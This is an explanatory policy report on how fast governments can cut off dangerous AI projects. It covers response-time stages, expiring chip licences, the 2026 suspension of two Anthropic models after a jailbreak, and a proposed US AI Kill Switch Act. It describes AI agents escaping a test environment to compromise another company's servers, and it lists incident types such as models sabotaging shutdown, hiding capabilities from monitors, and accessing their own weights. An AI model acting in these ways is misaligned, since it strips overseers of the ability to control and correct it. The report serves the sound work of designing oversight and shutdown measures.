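# Making AI supply cutoffs faster: standing shutdown powers, expiring chip licences and triggers agreed in advance

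## Where does the time go between an AI emergency and a working cutoff?

A supply cutoff stops the flow or use of something an artificial intelligence (AI) project depends on, such as the specialised chips used to train and run models, computing capacity in a data centre, rented cloud services, or access to a finished model over the internet. Governments have used such measures for trade and security reasons for years; the United States, for instance, has blocked sales of advanced AI chips to China. More recently, researchers and legislators have asked whether a cutoff could also stop an AI project that has become dangerous, and how long that would take. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government's readiness, suggested examining the ability to shut down a data centre quickly.

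The usual examples of an AI emergency are a model that helps somebody design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line) that escapes the control of the people running it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at the scale of a major natural disaster. It reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and epidemics.

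Speed matters because a trained model is a file that people can copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and doubts that a government could ever prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip), but running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few. A cutoff during training, or while the model is still in a few known buildings, can therefore end the problem, but one that comes some weeks later may not. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that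 had spread across personal computers.

### The four parts of response time

Response time is the time from the start of a danger to the moment a cutoff takes effect. It has four parts:

response time = detection + decision + implementation + binding

Detection runs from the start of the danger until somebody who can act knows about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, a government that wanted to shut down the source would not have known which company to contact. Detection also requires somebody to recognise what an alarm means. Before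 a gas release killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, pressure alarms went off in the control room, but the operators blamed a familiar fault.

The decision stage runs from that knowledge to an order from someone entitled to give it. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration, the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March, all before anyone had a finding on the cause. For AI the decision could easily take longer, because nobody has settled what would justify an order. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so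 officials would have to argue about the criterion and the facts at the same time.

In emergencies outside AI, detection and decision together have taken anything from minutes to days. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, whereas Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around 56 hours after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Ortega proposes that AI companies report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering them. That would limit the delay between a company discovering an incident and the government learning of it, but not the time the company takes to discover it.

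Implementation runs from the order to the moment the people who control the chips or the model have carried it out. It can be short when one company holds the controls. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a US government order in June 2026. Implementation takes longer when more parties share control. Perez points out that with AI agents, the developer, the business using the agent and the owner of the servers can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. It takes longer still if nobody knows where the chips are, which is why Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) treats locating them as a first step. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in.

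People tend to forget binding, the gap between carrying out an order and reducing what the project can do. Cutting power to a chip stops its computation immediately. When a customs officer turns back a shipment of new chips, the order has been fully carried out, but the project still has every chip it had the day before.

The sum simplifies real events. Hugging Face's defenders stopped an attack before anyone had identified its source, so a local stop came before full detection. A stop can also be incomplete, because a switched-off agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems keep executing. The sum is still useful for seeing what a given proposal would speed up.

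### New chips and installed chips

How long a cutoff takes to bind depends most on what it targets. A ban on sales doesn't affect the installed base, the AI chips already delivered and running. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that a public reserve buying up new chips and releasing them gradually would slow AI progress without rolling it back, because projects would keep the computing power they already had.

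A sales ban would shrink the stock of AI chips slowly. The chips typically have a working life of only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. If they last four years and owners bought them at an even rate, a complete ban would remove about 2 per cent of the installed chips in its first month and a quarter in its first year. The actual decline would be slower, because buyers have bought more chips each year, which makes the stock younger than this assumes, and owners facing a ban would presumably keep old chips running longer. The ban would also stop the stock from growing, but that would take time to matter too. On a rough estimate, a project needs six months to a year to obtain and install new chips and about as long again, or longer, to produce a new model with them, so the ban would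 start to prevent new models only after a year or two.

A sales ban can still help. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. If that is roughly right, most of the computing power of the near future has not been built yet, and halting production would prevent it. They describe a moratorium on chip production as one possible plan for governments. Its attraction is that nearly all the relevant chips come from dozens of large, expensive factories, which rival states could check fairly easily. They add that a moratorium's effect depends on how soon it starts. It suits a government that sees a danger coming years ahead, but does very little in an emergency already under way.

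An order to stop running chips takes effect immediately, but only on the chips it reaches. Authorities might order operators to shut machines down or, if necessary, cut the electricity to the site. A copied model can run on a few GPUs in an unknown basement, which an order to a large data centre would not affect. Stopping chips also disrupts far more than a sales ban, because it halts any useful work they were doing. For that reason, Barnett treats powering off chips, with inspectors from rival states confirming it, as a last resort.

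### Three ways to save time in advance

Most proposals for faster cutoffs involve doing some of the work before the emergency. They differ in which part of the delay they shorten.

Pre-authorization means that a government settles the legal power, criteria and procedure beforehand, while a person still gives the order. The plainest case is a standing emergency authority, a law that lets a named official order an AI shutdown at once when stated conditions are met. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX under a power it already had, so it needed no court or new statute. Pre-authorization mainly shortens the decision. It also shortens implementation if the preparation includes practical steps such as keeping a current list of data centres, having contacts who answer the phone at night, and running drills with operators. It does not speed up detection or binding. Even if an official could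 ban chip sales within an hour, for example, the chips already installed would keep running.

An automatic cutoff takes effect when a defined condition is met, without anyone making a new decision. Chemical plants have such systems, in which sensors measure pressure or temperature and close valves when it crosses a limit. This takes the decision out of the emergency almost entirely and can make implementation nearly instant. But somebody must define the condition in advance in a form that an instrument can measure, which is easy for pressure and hard for "this AI system has escaped control". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) would therefore use automatic circuit-breakers only for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, because breaking the connection ends them. These circuit-breakers would be modelled on trading halts in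 stock markets and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. Against an AI system that works against its operators on purpose, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation by people with the authority to order it, since an adversary adapts to the response. The distinction seems sound, though officials may not know at the start of an incident which of the two they are facing.

Under a reversed default, inaction leads to a stop, and continuing needs a fresh approval. An ordinary stop requires someone to act, and people are bad at interrupting things. In February 2026 riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, Perez reports, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. For AI, the leading version of a reversed default is the expiring chip licence, a cryptographic permission that lets a chip do a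 limited amount of work before the owner must renew it. Researchers call the technique offline licensing, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why expiring licences might work where an ordinary off-switch would not. No one can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The proposed chips instead contain a dead-man's switch, which stops them unless they keep receiving approval. An expiring licence therefore removes most of the implementation time for chips that officials cannot find, although it adds a wait until the current licence runs out. Its effect on detection and decision time depends on how renewals work. If the licensing office asks for evidence of safety each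 time, a danger that nobody has noticed might still lead to a stop. If a server renews every licence routinely, someone still has to notice the danger and decide to stop the renewals, which takes as long as before.

### When the control signal disappears

Any cutoff that relies on a signal needs a rule for what happens if the signal is lost. A fail-closed system stops, and a fail-open system keeps running. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway contains an early example of failing closed. A driver who ran over a warning charge on the rails had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal. A chip with an expiring licence also fails closed, whereas one that waits for an "off" message keeps running if the message never arrives.

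The owner of a fail-open chip can escape a cutoff by unplugging a network cable. With a fail-closed chip, an attacker or a broken connection could halt legitimate work, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorizer's keys would disable the chips for good. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore contact, and backup copies of the keys in several places. But the longer the licence lasts, the longer a dangerous project can run after the licensing office stops renewing its licence.

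Shutting a machine down can also endanger things that depend on it. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left its locomotive shut down. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, so their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. The designer of a data centre that fails closed would have to ask which outside systems depend on it.

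### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI project becomes dangerous on day 0. The government needs 5 days to find out, 30 days to agree on a response and establish that it has the legal power to act, and 5 days to get the order to the right companies and have them comply. Suppose also that a chip stops computing as soon as its operator shuts it down, so binding takes no time in that case.

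| Measure | Detection | Decision | Implementation | In force | Installed chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new chip sales | 5 days | 30 days | 5 days | day 40 | only as they wear out, over years |
| Ordinary shutdown order | 5 days | 30 days | 5 days | day 40 | day 40 |
| Pre-authorized shutdown order | 5 days | 1 day | 1 day | day 7 | day 7 |

The sales ban and the ordinary shutdown order come into force on the same day, but only the shutdown order affects what the project can do that week. Pre-authorization saves 33 days, 29 in the decision and 4 in implementation.

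The estimated saving of 33 days depends mostly on the assumption that an unprepared government takes 30 days to decide. If it improvised a decision in a week, its ordinary order would take effect on day 17, and pre-authorization would save only ten days. The one day assumed for a pre-authorized decision may also be too short. The US aviation regulator had standing authority, a visible hazard and evidence from two crashes, but still took three days after the second crash to ground the 737 MAX. If the decision took three days, the pre-authorized stop would come on day 9.

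Pre-authorization cannot shorten detection, which already takes 5 of the 7 days in the fast case. If the danger went unnoticed for 60 days instead of 5, the ordinary order would take effect on day 95 and the pre-authorized one on day 62. Pre-authorization would still save 33 days, but the project would have had two months to finish training or copy the model elsewhere.

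## How fast can governments act with the powers they already have?

The worked example allowed an unprepared government 30 days to decide on a cutoff. In June 2026 the US government, which had no AI shutdown law, took about one day. The case is a fairly good measure of how quickly existing powers can work, because both sides briefed reporters at length and the company published its own times.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic rates the underlying model above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government feared that outsiders would jailbreak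 Fable 5, meaning get past its classifiers, and use it for cyberattacks.

### The suspension, hour by hour

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak within two days of the release. Accounts differ on how the government heard of it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a White House call about another subject, then repeated it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If the first account is right, the government found out partly by luck.

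The US government could perhaps have known sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had also tested Fable 5, and on 9 June a member of its staff posted that the team had built a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It is unclear whether that finding influenced the order.

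On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met the White House cyber director, the chief of staff and other senior officials, and the administration consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which cites a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company at 1 pm Eastern time that day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over three calls that the jailbreak was minor, and the models were still up when the 90 minutes ran out.

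The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The 90-minute deadline therefore came from an informal demand, and the order itself took effect at once.

Anthropic posted a public notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, if the outage tracker IsDown's clock runs on universal time. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has a time-stamped copy of the notice. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, posted a notice 36 minutes later that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

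| Part of the response time | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | public release, 9 June | Jassy's call, 11 June | about 2 days |
| Decision | Jassy's call, 11 June | letter, 5:21 pm on 12 June | about 1 day |
| Implementation | letter, 5:21 pm | users lose access, about 10 pm | under 5 hours |
| Binding | users lose access | users lose access | none |

The whole response took between three and four days. The cutoff took effect without extra delay because the models ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so public use ended when they switched off access.

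The government would probably have taken longer than a day to decide if it had not already been considering export controls. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with them about two weeks before the decision, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, add that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So by 12 June, officials had already chosen export controls and only had to decide whether to use them.

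Lifting the controls took far longer than imposing them. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

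The delay was partly because nobody had decided beforehand what would count as fixing the problem. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what criteria the department would use to restore access and who would decide (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Even the partial release was provisional, as Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

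### Why the letter was so fast

Lutnick used an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, usually restricts a product by publishing a rule. With an is-informed letter, it instead privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of sale or transfer. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or wait for comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

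The letters also avoid negotiation inside the government. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval and that this one went through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The company has a strong reason to comply before disputing the letter, since Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties.

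Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

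The letter affected users inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's order covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

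The legal basis for all of this is doubtful. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but never receive the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that authority now.

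The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which researchers call distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, argued before the letter became public that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyberweapon, though that would not obviously justify blocking every answer to every foreigner.

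No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by the company's lawyers, Spencer Fane. The legal doubts didn't slow the cutoff, because Anthropic complied within hours. A developer that refused and sought an injunction might have kept its models running for some time, so the under-five-hour figure doesn't show how quickly the letter would work against a company that resists.

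### Was the order justified?

The administration argued that a trusted company had demonstrated a dangerous flaw and that Anthropic would not deal with it. David Sacks, a presidential technology adviser, said that the jailbreak made a working cyberweapon available and that Anthropic had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. Axios counted at least five companies besides Amazon that called officials to complain on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Concern about China also played a part, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

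Anthropic replied that the government had been told about the release in advance and had not objected, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline barely hindered attackers, because they could have used another model.

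On the Amazon jailbreak itself, Anthropic's argument seems stronger than the government's. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, and the government disclosed no specific finding that others could check against them. Kessler told the House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. When pressed, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

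The British result is better evidence for the government's broader worry. The institute's team said it had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and over two further days it got Fable 5 to carry out some multi-step malicious tasks. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. But officials who saw a safeguard partly fail within days could reasonably have doubted that it would last for months.

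*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that there was no jailbreak, but that the White House needs the ability to take such a model offline and that Anthropic should have withdrawn it when the government asked. These views seem consistent, because a company can believe an alarm is false and still pause a product for a few days while others check. But in this case it took 19 days, which gives companies a reason to resist next time. Critics also suspected the government of holding a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year.

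### What the order left running

The order stopped public access to two models. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the company kept its chips and could continue training. During the suspension it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

The same letter would therefore do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it, such as the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment a month later. It could even make things worse because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a control that locks out foreign employees may bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until 26 June, two weeks into the suspension, and then only for Mythos 5.

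Even the worldwide loss of access was a side effect. Lutnick's letter ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners out, and the company could have kept serving Americans if it had known which users were American. A developer that verified nationality at sign-up could comply with an identical letter and still serve attackers who are US citizens. Such a letter also wouldn't stop people from using an openly downloadable model, because they would already have their own copies, and the export regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

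### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI delayed the wider release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and without any order. It previewed the model to officials, then on 26 June gave it to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step, and the public release followed about two weeks later, on or around 9 July. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements dating back to 2024.

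An executive order of 2 June had set up a similar framework. Developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on a list of trusted early users. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, so developers can refuse. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI is unlikely to have seen the request as purely friendly.

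Delaying a release saves response time because testers can look for the danger before the public has access, and a model that fails the tests never has to be recalled. But the arrangement works only if the developer comes forward, and only for models it intends to release. It also may not last, since OpenAI called the government reviews of its model unsustainable.

Voluntary requests seem to work best when they cause the company little disruption. Some weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic says it did so quickly. But Anthropic refused when the government asked it to withdraw a model it had just offered to hundreds of millions of people.

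### Other powers already on the books

Governments could use other existing laws against an AI project. Of those in the table, only the EU's was written with AI models in mind.

| Power | Who decides | What it could stop | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter (US) | Commerce Department | foreigners' access to a model; sales of chips abroad | a finding of risk; no public process |
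| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | President | transactions with a foreign interest, including some cloud services | a declared national emergency over a foreign threat |
| Defense Production Act (US) | President, through departments | use of scarce chips, services or facilities | a finding that national defence requires it |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | European Commission | a general-purpose model's availability in the EU | the Commission must consider the step necessary and appropriate |
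| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 (UK) | King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | almost any specified activity in the UK | an urgent emergency that existing law cannot handle |

A president can invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US financial sanctions, within a day. The law requires a declared emergency, and one has been in place since a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to information technology. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so a president could plausibly use the law to cut off a foreign project that rents American computing.

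The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a poor fit for a dangerous domestic project because the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. Congress has also barred the president from using the Act against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review considers the Act an even weaker basis for the June order than export control was. Joe Biden did use the Act on AI in 2023, but to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

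The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, exists mainly to make companies produce things. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate scarce goods. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act allow directives that stop production of an item or prohibit the use of particular facilities, which on paper might cover a data centre. But the Act is meant to supply national defence. An official who used it to close a data centre because the work there was dangerous, rather than because the army needed the chips, would be going well beyond that purpose and could expect a lawsuit.

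The Defense Production Act's one notable use on AI was for detection. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest training runs and their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these American laws clearly gives an official the power to halt a training run or an escaped agent. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, want to create that power. The federal government can also put pressure on a developer through procurement. Earlier in 2026 it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and named the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost customers as a result, but its models kept running.

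The European Commission could not act in this way in June, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may now "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

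A company that wants to keep selling in Europe would probably comply long before that, so the power might work quickly in practice, but the Act sets no emergency timetable for it. National authorities can order the withdrawal of finished AI systems, as opposed to the models underneath them, within at most 15 working days. That is quick for product safety law, though Anthropic's models were down less than five hours after the letter arrived. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to take a model off the market. The article would also not reach a model that a company keeps for its own research, because the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market.

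The UK has the broadest power of the five. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the government can make regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 that prohibit almost any specified activity. Disruption of energy, money or communications counts as a threat to human welfare, so a severe AI-driven cyberattack would probably qualify. If waiting for the King's formal approval would cause serious delay, a senior minister can act alone.

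The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The harder condition to meet is that existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with the emergency. Partly for that reason, no government used the power in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

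In a clear emergency, British ministers could shut down a data centre in Britain. But if a model were running on American servers, they could probably do no more than order British networks to block it, and it would keep running for everyone else.

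## What would a standing power to order an AI shutdown add?

In June 2026 the US government improvised a cutoff in about a day using an export law. A standing emergency power would have saved little decision time in that case. But export controls do little about a training run or an escaped agent, and a company that fought the June letter in court would have had a reasonable chance of winning. A dedicated law could fix both problems and make companies prepare for a shutdown in advance.

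In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. A government that wants a standing shutdown power has to decide who may give the order, on what evidence and against whom. Small choices of wording can add weeks to the response time.

### An early attempt in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully, including the training run, and would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown, because no official could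 have ordered one directly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have an off-switch.

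### The AI Kill Switch Act, deadline by deadline

The closest federal equivalent is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Lieu also cited the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

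The act would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, roughly the SB 1047 threshold. It would bind companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

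| Step | Deadline | Part of the response time |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary makes rules requiring companies to be able to stop their models | 90 days after the act becomes law | implementation |
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it | detection |
| Secretary determines that an incident has occurred and gives an order | none | decision |
| Company preserves the model and its records, tells users and confirms that it has complied | as soon as practicable | implementation |
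| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force | none |
| Secretary replies | 5 days after the petition; no reply counts as a refusal | none |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order | none, unless the court suspends the order |
| Model returns to service | no rule | none |

The preparation duty would require a company to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, most of this preparation would save little time. Anthropic had no such duty in June, and its users still lost access in under five hours.

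The ability to suspend particular users may matter more. Anthropic shut everyone out in June because it could not tell which users were foreign. A company that can isolate a suspicious pattern of use could stop one attacker without cutting off its other customers. Officials should also decide faster, presumably because a mistaken order would do little damage. The Secretary would have to consider writing a graduated set of such measures into the rules, from slowing a model down to replacing it with an earlier version.

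The required abilities do not include halting a training run. An emergency order might still require the company to halt one, because the Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the company would not have had to prepare for this or practise it. SB 1047 was stricter on this point.

The act would do the most for the decision stage, because it supplies some of the thresholds that RAND's researchers found missing. A "covered incident" is any of these events, provided it happens outside testing:

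- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

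The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. That is a little more process than in June, when the export letter had no interagency review.

Once the order is out, delay no longer helps the company, because under the act a petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order. If the company petitions on the last permitted day and the Secretary takes the full five days, the model is off for a week before the company gets an answer. If the Secretary never replies, the model stays off. The act does not stop judges from suspending the order while they hear an appeal, but the company would find it much harder to argue that the government had no power to act at all, which was the best argument against the June letter.

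A company that broke the act would risk a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger penalty would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. But a developer that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day, and if it were sure that the order was a mistake, it might pay the fine rather than comply. The Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, so if a company refused to comply, a lawsuit by the Attorney General would be faster. The act allows such a lawsuit even when a violation is only about to occur.

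The penalties also have an exception for technical defects, which do not count as violations if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. The drafters may have had minor faults in mind, but the exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. Read literally, it would excuse a company whose off-switch failed when the government needed it, as long as the company fixed the fault in time.

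### Where the act would still be slow

The 15-day reporting window is the largest delay the act leaves in place. Suppose a model starts sabotaging shutdown instructions on day 0 and its developer notices on day 1. If the developer uses the whole window, the government receives the report on day 16. If the government then takes a day to decide and the developer takes a day to comply, the model stops on day 18. The entire response in June took between three and four days. If the developer had to report within 24 hours, as Ortega proposes, the model would stop on day 4.

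Reporting windows this long make sense for collecting statistics, since a company needs time to find out what happened, but they are too slow for the first stage of an emergency procedure. California's SB 53 also allows 15 days in ordinary cases, but gives developers only 24 hours to tell an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal bill has no such exception, and adding one would probably save more time than any other provision in the bill.

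Companies can report before the window closes, and a frightened one might call the government within the hour. But the company that most needs stopping may report late.

The Secretary could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". For loss of control, sabotage or concealment by a model counts even if nobody has been hurt, so a model that hid its abilities from a monitoring system could be offline the next day. The condition is much harder to meet when people misuse a model. If terrorists were using one to design a pathogen, the model might be doing what they wanted and hiding nothing, and the government might have to wait until 10 people had died. The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified either, because Amazon's researchers had found it and it had not yet caused damage on that scale.

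The drafters already had a forward-looking test. The ladder of milder measures that the Secretary must consider for the rules is meant for cases with evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. But this test describes what companies should be capable of, and the order power doesn't repeat it. Adding it to the order power would let the government order at least a temporary restriction before the harm occurs.

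An incident is covered only if it happens outside red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, or "other structured testing". This limit is sensible because developers regularly run tests that tempt a model to deceive its overseers or resist shutdown, and they publish the results. If each result could trigger a government shutdown, they would run fewer tests or keep quiet about them.

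But the exclusion also applies to reports, because the duty to report covers the same list of incidents. A developer that discovered in a test that its newest model hides dangerous abilities would not have to tell the government under this act. The earliest warnings are likely to come from tests, so the exclusion could delay detection by weeks or months. A better rule might require companies to report the worst test results but not allow an order based on those results alone.

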